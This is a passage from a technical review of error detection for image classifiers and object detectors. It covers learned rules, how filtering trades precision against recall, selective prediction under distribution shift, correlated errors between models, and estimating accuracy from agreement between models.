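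The team then retrained the image models with the recovered constraints, using Logic Tensor Networks, a method that adds a penalty to the training loss when predictions violate logical rules. Accuracy on the narrow labels rose from 54.35% to 62.43% for military vehicles, from 57.68% to 60.11% for OpenImages and from 85.76% to 86.29% for ImageNet. The share of military images with contradictory labels fell from 7.77% to 5.37%. On ImageNet, only three fewer images out of 2,100 had contradictory labels, because few had them to begin with. The experiment does not include a model retrained with the true hierarchy, which would show how much the missing or mistaken constraints worsened the results.

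These figures also show that a consistency check on a single model can find few of its errors. The original model gave contradictory labels to 126 of the 1,621 military test images, but its narrow label was wrong on about 740. Even a perfect list of constraints would therefore have exposed at most about 17% of the images with errors, because the two labels were compatible in the rest.

### Later uses

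In 2025, the group began using the rules on object detectors. Ngu and colleagues applied DetRuleLearn to the six detectors of the MDS-A benchmark with ε set to 0.5, so applying the rules could in principle lose half of all real objects. Leiva and colleagues passed the flags to abduction, the step that weighs all the detectors' predictions together. The 2026 paper kept the rule learner but replaced the hand-designed cues with one computed from each detector's internal features.

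Yang and colleagues adapted DetRuleLearn for their algebra system. Equations have no class, so each rule consists only of a cue. They report that about 100 labelled examples are enough to learn which cues matter.

Shakarian and colleagues restated the theory in terms of probability and showed that its main results do not require the cues to be independent of one another. They also introduced distribution-invariant cues. A cue is distribution-invariant for a class and a set of conditions, such as fog, if under each condition the predictions it flags are correct no more often than the model's predictions of that class overall. Using such a cue would not reduce precision under any of those conditions.

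Cues based on appearance or size often lack this property. If a drone flies twice as high as during training, every object covers about a quarter of its former area, and a cue for unusual box sizes may flag almost everything. A test for green might fail on trees covered in snow. Logical inconsistency is only partly invariant, although Shakarian and colleagues argue that it clearly is. If a model labels a car both "Toyota" and "US", one of the labels must be wrong whatever the conditions. But which one is usually wrong may change with the conditions, and the learned rule always flags "Toyota".

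### The problem with learning from training data

The main weakness of these rules is that the algorithm usually learns them from the model's own training data. A well-fitted model makes few errors on that data, so the algorithm has few examples of errors to learn from. The invented example, with 60 errors in 200 predictions, would be unusual. Suppose a detector labels 3,000 training objects as vehicles and only 30 of the labels are wrong. A cue that flags six of these errors and two correct predictions has a confidence of 75%, but this figure is based on only eight predictions. If people propose dozens of candidate cues, a few may reach that confidence by chance.

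The errors in the training data may also differ from the ones the rules need to catch. A detector's remaining mistakes on clear training images probably involve hidden objects, rare shapes and faulty labels. In fog, it makes new mistakes because everything has low contrast. The algorithm cannot learn a cue for a type of error that did not occur in training. It also cannot learn to forbid a pair of labels that the model never predicted, because that constraint would have caught no errors in training.

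Two results fit this explanation. When Ngu and colleagues applied their rules to images with mixed weather, the scores of three of the six detectors did not change. In the 2026 paper by Leiva and colleagues, the error predictors trained on each detector's own training images were right about most of the errors they flagged on the shifted test sets (average precision 0.74), but they missed about four out of five errors (recall 0.19). Neither experiment isolates the cause, and an overly strict threshold could also produce low recall.

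Xi and colleagues provide more direct evidence that data from the new conditions helps. They removed walking and driving from the training data, then tested the classifiers on tracks that included both. Rules learned from the original data improved accuracy by 6% to 9%. When the team added 20% of the available labelled examples of the missing classes, the improvement rose to 17% or 18%. Some of this gain came from correction rules, which could now assign the two missing labels.

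Such labels do not exist in a novel environment, but developers can still collect more useful errors before deployment. Under Xi and colleagues' definition, the rules can be learned from any labelled data, not only the model's training data. Developers could hold back some images from training and learn the rules from the model's errors on those. With MDS-A, they could also run the fog detector on the labelled training images for rain, snow, dust and leaves. They would then learn the rules from errors caused by a change in weather, though not from errors in the mixed weather of the test sets.

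## What filtering costs in lost detections

The simplest way to use an error detection rule is to delete every prediction it flags. Deleting predictions cannot add correct detections, so recall stays the same or falls. Whether the gain in precision is worth any loss of recall depends on how often the rule is right, how many predictions it flags and how good the detector was before filtering.

### The precision and recall identities

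Shakarian and colleagues give exact formulas for both effects. For one class, let P and R be the detector's precision and recall, s the rule's support (the share of the class's predictions that it flags) and c its confidence (the share of flagged predictions that are wrong). Then:

change in precision = s/(1 − s) × (c − (1 − P))

loss of recall = (1 − c) × s × R/P

In the formula for precision, 1 − P is the share of all predictions that are wrong. A rule that flagged predictions at random would have a confidence of 1 − P, so precision rises only if the rule does better than chance. The factor s/(1 − s) is the number of deleted predictions divided by the number kept, so a rule that flags few predictions has little effect on precision.

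In the formula for recall, (1 − c) × s is the share of predictions that are correct but deleted. Multiplying this by R/P, which equals the number of predictions divided by the number of real objects, converts it to a share of real objects.

Suppose a detector makes 100 predictions, 60 of them right, on images that contain 120 real objects. The table compares two possible cues.

| | No filter | Strict cue | Loose cue |
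|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions flagged | – | 20 | 15 |
| Correct predictions flagged | – | 5 | 15 |
| Support | – | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Confidence | – | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.375 |
| F1 | 0.545 | 0.564 | 0.474 |

For the strict cue, the formulas give a precision gain of 0.25/0.75 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.13 and a recall loss of 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.50/0.60 = 0.04. The loose cue also raises precision, because its confidence of 0.50 is above the 0.40 expected by chance. But it deletes a quarter of the correct detections, and F1 drops sharply.

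Xi and colleagues had already found the formula for recall, but for precision they had only an upper limit on the gain, c × s. For the strict cue this limit is 0.20, well above the true gain of 0.13.

Shakarian and colleagues also show that if a cue does at least as well as chance, its support cannot exceed the share of errors it catches. For example, the strict cue flags 25% of all predictions and 50% of the errors. A developer can therefore rule out a weak cue by looking only at the errors. If such a cue appears on 2% of the errors, it can appear on at most 2% of all predictions, too few to make much difference.

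### When a filter raises F1

A filter needs to do more than beat chance to raise F1. Let T be the number of correct predictions, N the number of all predictions and G the number of real objects, so that F1 = 2T/(N + G). If the filter deletes k predictions, (1 − c)k of them are correct, and the result is:

new F1 = 2(T − (1 − c)k) / (N + G − k)

This is higher than the old F1 exactly when 1 − c is smaller than T/(N + G), which is half the old F1. The condition is therefore:

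c > 1 − F1/2

In the example, c has to exceed 1 − 0.545/2 = 0.73. The strict cue meets this condition, with c = 0.80, but the loose cue does not, with c = 0.50. The condition is always harder to meet than the one for precision, because T/(N + G) is smaller than T/N. It also means that a rule that is right at most half the time can never raise F1.

The lower a detector's F1, the higher the rule's confidence must be. A detector with an F1 of 0.70, which is typical of the MDS-A detectors in their own weather, needs a rule with a confidence above 0.65. At an F1 of 0.32, which most of them score on the second mixed set, the threshold rises to 0.84, and at 0.15 it rises to 0.925.

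In practice this is less severe than it looks, because errors are also more common after a shift, which raises the confidence of any cue that still works. Suppose a cue is five times as likely to appear on a wrong prediction as on a correct one. For the snow detector in its own weather, where precision is 0.75, the cue's confidence would be 0.625, just below the required 0.64. On the second mixed set, where precision is 0.44, its confidence would be 0.86, slightly above the required 0.84. The main danger is that the shift also makes the cue worse at distinguishing errors from correct predictions.

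### Filters on the MDS-A detectors

When Ngu and colleagues deleted the detections that the learned rules flagged, with ε set to 0.5, the scores of the maple-leaf, rain and fog detectors stayed the same. The table shows the other three detectors' scores before and after filtering.

The last two columns do not come from the paper. The first gives the rule's confidence, estimated from the published scores by assuming that they pool all classes. The second gives the confidence needed to raise F1. The published scores have only two decimals, so the estimates are rough, especially for the snow and dust detectors on set 2.

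| Detector | Mixed set | Precision | Recall | F1 | Estimated confidence | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effects | 1 | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.27 → 0.25 | 0.31 → 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| No effects | 2 | 0.16 → 0.54 | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| No effects | 3 | 0.50 → 0.65 | 0.35 → 0.30 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Snow | 1 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.50 | 0.57 → 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
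| Snow | 2 | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.26 → 0.25 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Snow | 3 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Dust | 1 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Dust | 2 | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Dust | 3 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.47 → 0.43 | 0.52 → 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

Precision rose in all nine cases, but F1 rose in only two, both for the detector trained without weather. On the first mixed set, the filter deleted roughly 4,100 of that detector's 8,600 predictions, and only about 220 of the deleted predictions were correct. The filter worked so well because the detector produced so many false alarms. Even after filtering, the detector's F1 was 0.36, far below the 0.55 to 0.57 that the other five detectors reach without a filter.

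The snow and dust detectors are more typical of a reasonably good model. On sets 1 and 3, a little over half of the predictions that their rules flagged were wrong. Removing the flagged predictions raises precision by 0.02 but lowers recall by 0.03 to 0.05.

Ngu and colleagues point out that recall fell by much less than the 0.5 that ε allowed. This is probably due more to the cues than to the limit. With such a loose limit, the learner could accept almost any cue, so the small losses suggest that the cues rarely appeared on correct predictions, or rarely appeared at all.

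When Leiva and colleagues raised the limit ε on the first mixed set in the 2025 paper, precision rose, recall fell and the remaining predictions contradicted each other less often. Xi and colleagues saw the same trade-off on GPS tracks, where recall never fell by more than ε. F1 peaked at different values of ε for different classes, so they suggest setting ε separately for each class. However, their test data resembled the training data. The learner calculates the limit on the data it learns from, so ε does not guarantee anything about recall in a new environment.

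The error predictors in the 2026 paper by Leiva and colleagues are near the break-even point. Their average precision, used here as c, ranges from 0.61 for the snow detector to 0.88 for the detector trained without weather, with a mean of 0.74. The best single detector has an average F1 of 0.55, so a filter would need a confidence above 0.73 to improve it, and weaker detectors would need a higher one. Deleting everything the predictors flag would therefore do little for the average detector and would probably make the snow detector worse. When the team combined these predictors with hand-designed cues, the filter caught more errors but also deleted more correct detections, and F1 hardly changed.

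### The reject option

Statisticians have long studied the same trade-off in classifiers that may decline to answer, under the names "reject option" and "selective prediction". C. K. Chow analysed it for character recognition in 1957. As *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) explains, Chow's rule is to give the most probable answer only if its probability is high enough, given the penalties for answering wrongly and for declining. If those penalties are 1 and 0.2, for example, the classifier should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right.

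The F1 condition works like Chow's rule with a threshold of F1/2. In the example above, the threshold is half of 0.545, or about 0.27, so a detection with a 30% chance of being right is worth keeping. Keeping such detections may suit a rescue team that checks every box by eye, but it would not suit a drone that drops supplies wherever it detects a pedestrian. A filter that lowers F1 can therefore still be the right choice if false alarms do serious harm.

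El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) described selective classifiers in terms of risk and coverage. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw a risk–coverage curve, one ranks the predictions by confidence, accepts them from most to least confident and plots the risk at each level of coverage. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv did this for deep networks in 2017. On ImageNet, they cut the top-5 error (how often the right label is missing from the network's five best guesses) to 2% by answering on only 60% of the images.

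Coverage is the share of predictions that pass the filter, while recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A classifier gives one answer per image, so its coverage is the share of images it still classifies. A detector can also miss objects altogether, and coverage does not count those misses. In the example, the strict cue lets through 75 of 100 predictions, a coverage of 75%, but the detector then finds only 46% of the real objects. Retention is the share of correct detections that survive the filter. Here it is 55/60, or 92%, and multiplying it by the original recall of 50% gives the new recall of 46%.

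*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with a perfect ranking, which accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. For a model with accuracy *a*, a perfect ranking has no errors up to a coverage of *a*, and its accuracy beyond that is *a* divided by the coverage. The same bound applies to a detector's precision. In the example, a perfect filter would reach a precision of 0.60/0.75 = 0.80 at a coverage of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the strict cue.

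They also show that recalibrating confidence scores helps little because a correction that only stretches or squeezes the scores leaves the predictions in the same order, so the filter accepts the same ones at any given coverage. Temperature scaling, the most common correction, can change the order slightly, but in their tests it hardly narrowed the gap to the perfect ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed it most.

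### Selective prediction under shift

Selective prediction works well when the test images resemble the data used to set the threshold. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a classifier to 92.9% accuracy on small photographs and used 1,000 labelled images to find a threshold that would keep the error rate below 5% with high statistical confidence. The filter accepted 85% of the test images, and 2% of the accepted answers were wrong. With 250 labelled images, no such threshold could be found for two of the study's five scores. The guarantee covers only images from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and the study did not test any others.

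A novel environment has no labelled images, and its distribution does not match the training data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises theory showing that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assumptions about the problem's structure or permission to abstain. Abstaining is therefore a reasonable response to an unknown shift, but it requires a way to tell which predictions to withhold.

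A classifier's confidence often becomes a less reliable guide to which of its predictions are correct when images differ from those it was trained on. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on images with increasingly severe artificial corruption and on tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. The stronger the shift, the further accuracy fell below what a perfect ranking of the predictions would have achieved at the same coverage.

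Heng and Soh (2025) report more encouraging results in *Know When to Abstain*. They show that the best possible score for an input is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the input is among the model's correct predictions with how probable it is among the wrong ones. They approximate this ratio by measuring whether the model's internal features for an image are closer to those of training images it classified correctly or to those of images it got wrong. They combine this measure with the gap between the model's two highest raw outputs.

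The table shows how far each score was from a perfect ranking for EVA, a strong image classifier. A value of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than a random order.

| Test images | Highest class probability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.256 | 0.155 |
| ImageNet plus corrupted images | 0.215 | 0.143 |
| ImageNet plus sketches | 0.319 | 0.172 |

The combined score was better on all three, and the shift barely worsened it. These results differ from Rabanser and Papernot's partly because the measures differ. Heng and Soh adjust for how many errors the classifier makes, while the gap in Rabanser and Papernot's tests tends to grow with the number of errors even if the ranking is equally good. Heng and Soh also mixed shifted images with ordinary ones, so a score could do well partly by separating corrupted images from the rest. In a novel environment every image comes from the new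 conditions, so this separation helps little.

The closest test for detectors is in Patel and Jung (2026), *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. They studied groups of four networks that detect cars in laser scans from the KITTI and nuScenes driving datasets. A detection counted only if at least three of the four agreed on it, and the system then rejected detections whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. They chose the threshold under one condition and applied it unchanged under another, for example moving from clear weather to rain or from near cars to distant ones.

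The strictest limit that any threshold could meet was 1% wrong detections among those accepted, averaged over frames. Thresholds that still met this limit under the new condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen under the new condition did little better, with a median of at most 33%, so these detectors lost correct detections mainly because of the 1% limit rather than the shift in conditions.

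The three-network vote also filtered detections before any threshold was applied. On nuScenes, the detections that passed the vote matched only 40% of the labelled cars. Keeping 29% of those matches would leave about 12% of the labelled cars.

The shift from clear weather to rain mattered more with a looser limit of 10%. When Patel and Jung reused one clear-weather threshold in rain, the average share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9% to 17%. The uncertainty score still separated wrong detections from correct ones as well as before, but wrong detections had risen from 33% to 42% overall and were spread differently over the frames. Checking that a score still ranks detections well therefore does not show that an old threshold is safe.

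These results treat each frame as independent, although neighbouring frames show the same cars. When Patel and Jung treated each recording as the independent unit instead, only 5 of 240 comparisons were conclusive, all at the 10% limit.

### Relabelling instead of deleting

A system could avoid losing an object by relabelling it instead of deleting it. The theorem by Shakarian and colleagues mentioned earlier limits this, because relabelling can lower the precision of the new class.

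For example, suppose a detector labels 50 objects as construction, 40 of them correctly, and a rule flags 25 objects labelled as vehicles. If 10 of those 25 are actually construction, relabelling all 25 as construction gives 75 construction labels, of which 50 are correct. Precision for construction falls from 0.80 to 0.67. The proof uses the same averaging, since combining a group that is 80% correct with one that is 40% correct gives a precision between the two.

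Shakarian and colleagues also explain why this situation is common. A well-trained model outputs the label with the highest estimated probability. If the model cannot tell a group of objects apart, that label may be the best single guess even though it is wrong for most of them, as with the GPS tracks labelled "bus" in the earlier example.

Rejected labels are harder to correct when there are more classes. If there are only two, the other label must be the right one, but if there are five, four candidates remain. Shakarian and colleagues note that correction did little for recall in the GPS study, which had five classes, but raised it in the work on metal prices. Detectors can also draw a box around empty ground, and such a box has no correct label.

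However, the theorem concerns precision, and relabelling can be worthwhile even when it lowers precision. If the images in the example contain 60 construction objects, relabelling raises the F1 for construction from 0.727 to 0.741, because the gain from finding 10 more objects outweighs the loss from adding 15 false labels. By the same algebra as before, adding labels to a class raises its F1 if the fraction of them that are correct is more than half the class's current F1, or 36% here.

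When a detector's best guess is suspect, it is hard to know which label should replace it. Another detector's label for the same object can serve as a candidate, and if that label is correct, deleting the first detector's label does not lose the object.

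## What agreement and contradiction between models reveal

When two detectors contradict each other, at least one is wrong, because the classes are mutually exclusive. In their 2026 paper, Leiva and colleagues say this exclusion is the only domain knowledge they use to judge consistency, and that it holds in any new environment. How much a consistency check reveals depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

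### What follows from logic alone

Suppose models A and B label the same set of objects, and their labels differ on a share D of them. Each of those objects has at least one wrong label, so:

error rate of A + error rate of B ≥ D

If two models give different labels to 30% of the objects, at least one of the models is wrong on 15% or more of all the objects. The same reasoning applies to larger groups. If six detectors label an object, and three give one label, two give another and one gives a third, at least three of them are wrong, because at most three can have the right label.

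The disagreement rate D puts no upper limit on the models' error rates, because two models that agree on every object may both be right every time or both be wrong every time. Where their labels match, the models are right or wrong together, so their error rates can differ by at most D. If a team knew A's error rate, it could add D to get an upper limit on B's, but in a novel environment it doesn't know either rate.

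A missed object produces no label and therefore no contradiction. Mediocre detectors can also agree almost perfectly. The color and infrared detectors in the 2026 paper hardly ever contradicted each other, although the better one had an F1 of only 0.68.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops this asymmetry between agreement and disagreement into a general method for classifiers. In its example, two graders, the language model GPT-4 and a panel of researchers, decided for each of 25 pairs of chatbot answers whether the first was better, the second was better or the two tied. Their published decisions differ on 11 pairs, so their error rates must add up to at least 44%. Measured against a vote of human experts, the rates add up to 96%, and 5 of the 14 decisions the graders agreed on were wrong.

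Corrada-Emmanuel uses such limits to build alarms. A user might require both graders to be right more than half the time on each of the three possible decisions. A program then checks every possible answer key, using only the number of times each grader gave each decision. If no key would let both graders meet the requirement, the alarm goes off.

He reports that any accuracy requirement above 46% triggers the alarm in this example, but the published counts do not support this. The panel chose "first" 5 times, "second" 10 times and "tie" 10 times, and GPT-4 chose them 4, 18 and 3 times. If the correct answers were "first" 6 times, "second" 15 times and "tie" 4 times, both graders could be right on at least two thirds of the cases for each answer. The alarm is therefore certain only for requirements above 67%.

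This method assumes only one thing about the data, that a correct answer exists, so a distribution shift cannot invalidate it. But Corrada-Emmanuel compares it to a smoke alarm, because it signals a problem without identifying the cause. It also can't detect an error when all the models make the same one.

### How much independence matters

Agreement is strong evidence of correctness only if the models' errors are largely independent. Suppose three models each have an error rate of 0.3 on a task with four equally likely classes. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. When all three are wrong, they choose the same label one time in nine, so they agree on a wrong label with probability 0.003. They agree on the correct label with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so fewer than 1% of unanimous labels are wrong.

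If the models' errors coincide completely, the models agree on every object, and 30% of their unanimous labels are wrong. Each model is as accurate as before, but a unanimous wrong label is 100 times as likely.

Real models fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for two models that judge whether claims are true. If p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

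probability that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have an error rate of 0.3 and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the probability that both are wrong is 0.153, compared with 0.09 for independent errors. Disagreement between the models then reveals 49% of the first model's errors, instead of 70%.

Even unrelated models can make correlated errors, because some inputs are hard for every model. Suppose two detectors each mislabel 10% of clearly visible objects and 50% of partly hidden ones, and half the objects are partly hidden. Each detector's overall error rate is 30%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on 13% of the objects, instead of the 9% expected if their errors were independent overall. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) traces this explanation to work from the 1980s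 on separately written computer programs. Bad weather that hides some objects and leaves others clear would have the same effect.

### Evidence on shared errors

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and putting the outputs to a vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers then ran each version on a million random test cases.

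Each version was right on more than 99% of the tests, and six never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on roughly 126 tests. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight versions failed at once. Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. For instance, more than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson warn that their result covers only one application. They also say the approach isn't useless, only less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts.

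*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Taking the majority result of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so combining versions can help a good deal even when they share some errors.

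Most of the recent measurements concern language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and in a larger collection, so did models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers.

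When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the right answer often lost the vote. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading language models, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

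Pairing models from different families does little to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read each model's judgment of a claim from its internal activity. When they paired models from different families instead of the same one, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. The models' individual error rates accounted for about half of the shared errors, and a model whose errors are less correlated with another's may also be less accurate.

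Running the same model again is an even weaker check. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested whether six vision-language models could follow a path and report a sequence of eight colors. When two runs of one model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, although a great many wrong sequences were possible.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes a direct measure of how much object detectors' errors overlap. The measure is 1 minus the proportion of wrong results that all the detectors have in common on each image, averaged over the images, so a higher value means less overlap. Calculating it requires the true labels, so a team can do this before deployment but not in a novel environment.

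Leiva and colleagues' method does not use such a measure. It learns each detector's rules separately and, by design, assumes no knowledge of how the detectors perform together. The six detectors for MDS-A were trained on different weather conditions, so some of their errors should differ. But they have the same architecture and were trained on the same simulated city, so they may share more errors than the differences in their training suggest.

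### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Several methods use agreement between models to estimate accuracy without labels from the new setting. Each assumes something about the models' errors or how the data has changed.

Platanios and colleagues (2014) start from an equation for two models that choose between two labels. The models agree if both are right or both are wrong, so:

agreement rate = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2 × probability that both are wrong

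Here e₁ and e₂ are the models' error rates. If errors are independent, the last probability is e₁ × e₂. Three models then give three equations with three unknowns, and only one solution makes every model better than chance. For example, if the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the inputs, the error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%.

Shared errors make these estimates too optimistic. Suppose three models each have an error rate of 30%, and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.3. Each pair agrees on 70.6% of the inputs, and solving the equations with that figure gives an error rate of only 18%. If the models were identical, the estimate would be zero. Other researchers have extended the approach to dependent errors, but Gorbett and colleagues point out that these estimators still need an assumption about how errors occur together. A shift in the data that makes some inputs hard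 for every model can violate that assumption, and agreement alone would not reveal the problem.

Another method compares networks that differ only in the randomness of their training. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that the expected disagreement rate between two such networks equals their expected error rate if the networks are well calibrated as a group. This result is called the generalization disagreement equality.

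For example, suppose 80% of the networks label each of 100 images "vehicle" and 20% label it "pedestrian". If the group is calibrated, 80 of the images show vehicles and 20 show pedestrians. A randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Two randomly chosen networks also disagree with probability 0.32, because one must choose "vehicle" and the other "pedestrian".

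Now suppose that in fog the networks answer in the same proportions, but only 50 of the images show vehicles. The error rate rises to 0.50 while the disagreement rate stays at 0.32. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) objects that the equality between the two rates follows trivially from calibration, and that the disagreement rate is just the error rate the networks predict for themselves. This is a serious limitation in a new environment, where confidence scores tend to become miscalibrated.

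*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) presents a method for estimating accuracy under distribution shift. It builds on an earlier finding that, across many models, accuracy on shifted data often rises linearly with accuracy on ordinary data. Finding this line requires labels for the shifted data. But when accuracy follows a line, the agreement between pairs of neural networks usually follows almost the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels.

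Suppose one pair of models agrees on 80% of ordinary images and 60% of shifted ones, and another pair agrees on 90% and 75%. The line through these two points has a slope of 1.5. A model that is right on 86% of ordinary images should therefore be right on about 69% of the shifted ones. A team would use many pairs and check whether their points form a line.

This worked on a wide range of benchmarks, and *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts it to large pre-trained models. But the original paper does not present the pattern as universal, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that it fails under some shifts. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the method would systematically overestimate accuracy when models rely on a misleading association in the training data. For instance, if nearly all vehicles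 in the training images are on roads, several models may learn to use the road as a clue. They could then agree on the same wrong label for a vehicle in a field.

The method is also difficult to apply to the MDS-A detectors because it compares models on one set of ordinary data, and the ordinary weather is different for each of these detectors.

Disagreement can also give an upper limit on error if one accepts an assumption about the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second model, called a critic, to agree with the original model on the old data but disagree with it as much as possible on unlabelled new data. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate of disagreement on the new data minus the rate on the old. The limit is then:

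error on new data ≤ error on old data + disagreement discrepancy + allowance for sample size

A model's error rate is how often it disagrees with the true labels. If even the critic that disagrees with the model most does so rarely on the new data, the true labels probably disagree with it rarely too. For example, if the model's error rate is 10% on the old data and the critic reaches a discrepancy of 25%, the model's error rate on the new data is at most 35% plus the allowance.

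The limit on the model's error assumes that the true labels do not disagree with the model more than the critic does. Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the critic to simple functions of the model's internal features, so the limit can fail if the shift has made those features much less useful. They acknowledge that no limit on error under distribution shift is possible without assumptions. In practice, training also may not find the strongest critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) explains that a weak critic makes the limit look tight when the true error may exceed it.

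These methods estimate or limit the error rate over a whole set of inputs. A rescue team could use them to detect that a detector has become unreliable, but not to decide which boxes to discard. They are also designed for classifiers, so a team using detectors would first have to match the boxes across detectors and would get no estimate of the objects that every detector missed.

### Contradiction as a distribution-invariant cue

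Error detection rules work on individual predictions, and a contradiction between models can be a cue. Shakarian and colleagues claim that logical inconsistency "clearly meets" their criteria for a distribution-invariant cue.

They call a cue error detecting for a given model, class and distribution d if:

P(label correct | cue present, d) ≤ P(label correct | d)

A distribution-invariant cue meets this condition for every distribution in a given set. Shakarian and colleagues also prove that a cue is error detecting exactly when deleting the predictions it flags does not lower precision.

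Contradiction does not always qualify. For example, suppose model A labels 100 objects as vehicles and is right about 60 of them. Model B labels the same objects, but the new conditions have made it much less accurate.

| | A's label is right | A's label is wrong | A's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| B contradicts A | 35 | 15 | 0.70 |
| B agrees with A | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |

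A's labels are correct more often when B contradicts them (70%) than overall (60%), so the cue is not error detecting. Deleting the 50 contradicted labels lowers A's precision from 0.60 to 0.50. The precision condition for filters gives the same result, because 30% of the contradicted labels are wrong, compared with 40% of all A's labels.

For contradiction to be a useful cue, model B must contradict model A's wrong labels at least as often as its correct ones. B contradicts a correct label whenever B is wrong, and a wrong label unless B makes the same mistake. If the two models' errors are independent and spread evenly over the classes, B only needs to be as accurate as random guessing, which is 25% with four classes, so even a badly degraded model could help.

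In the counterexample, the cue fails because B repeats 25 of A's 40 errors. If their errors were independent, B would repeat only about 8. Mixed weather could plausibly cause both shared and separate errors. For instance, dust might cause both detectors to label low walls as vehicles, while snow on real vehicles might cause only B to label them as construction.

The same objection applies to a contradiction within one model's output, such as the labels "Toyota" and "US" on one car.

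One could defend the claim by restricting the set of distributions, since a cue only has to work under the conditions in that set. Developers can test this for fog or rain if they have labelled images of both. Shakarian and colleagues also suggest using the cue's confidence, the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, to estimate how much distribution shift the cue can tolerate. If that share stayed at 80%, for example, the cue would remain error detecting until more than 80% of all the model's predictions of the class were wrong. But the confidence can change with the conditions, as it does when B degrades, and a team cannot measure it in a novel environment.

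Under any shift, each contradicted pair still contains at least one wrong label. In the counterexample, B's label is wrong in at least 35 of the 50 contradictions and A's in only 15, so deleting B's label would usually be the better choice. But the contradictions look the same whichever model has degraded, so choosing between the labels requires separate evidence about which model is more likely to be wrong.

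## Tracing a contradiction to its source

In the 1980s, computer scientists who wanted programs to troubleshoot electronic circuits developed consistency-based diagnosis, a general method for tracing contradictions. It lists the sets of faults that could explain a contradiction. The method also applies to a group of detectors, but choosing between the sets requires further assumptions.

### Conflict sets and diagnoses

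*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) starts from a list of components, a logical description of how each one behaves when it works normally, and some observations. If the observations contradict the assumption that every component works normally, at least one component is faulty.

Suppose three detectors draw a box around the same object. D1 labels it a pedestrian, while D2 and D3 label it a vehicle. Each detector is a component, and a normal detector gives the correct label. The integrity constraint is that no object is both a pedestrian and a vehicle.

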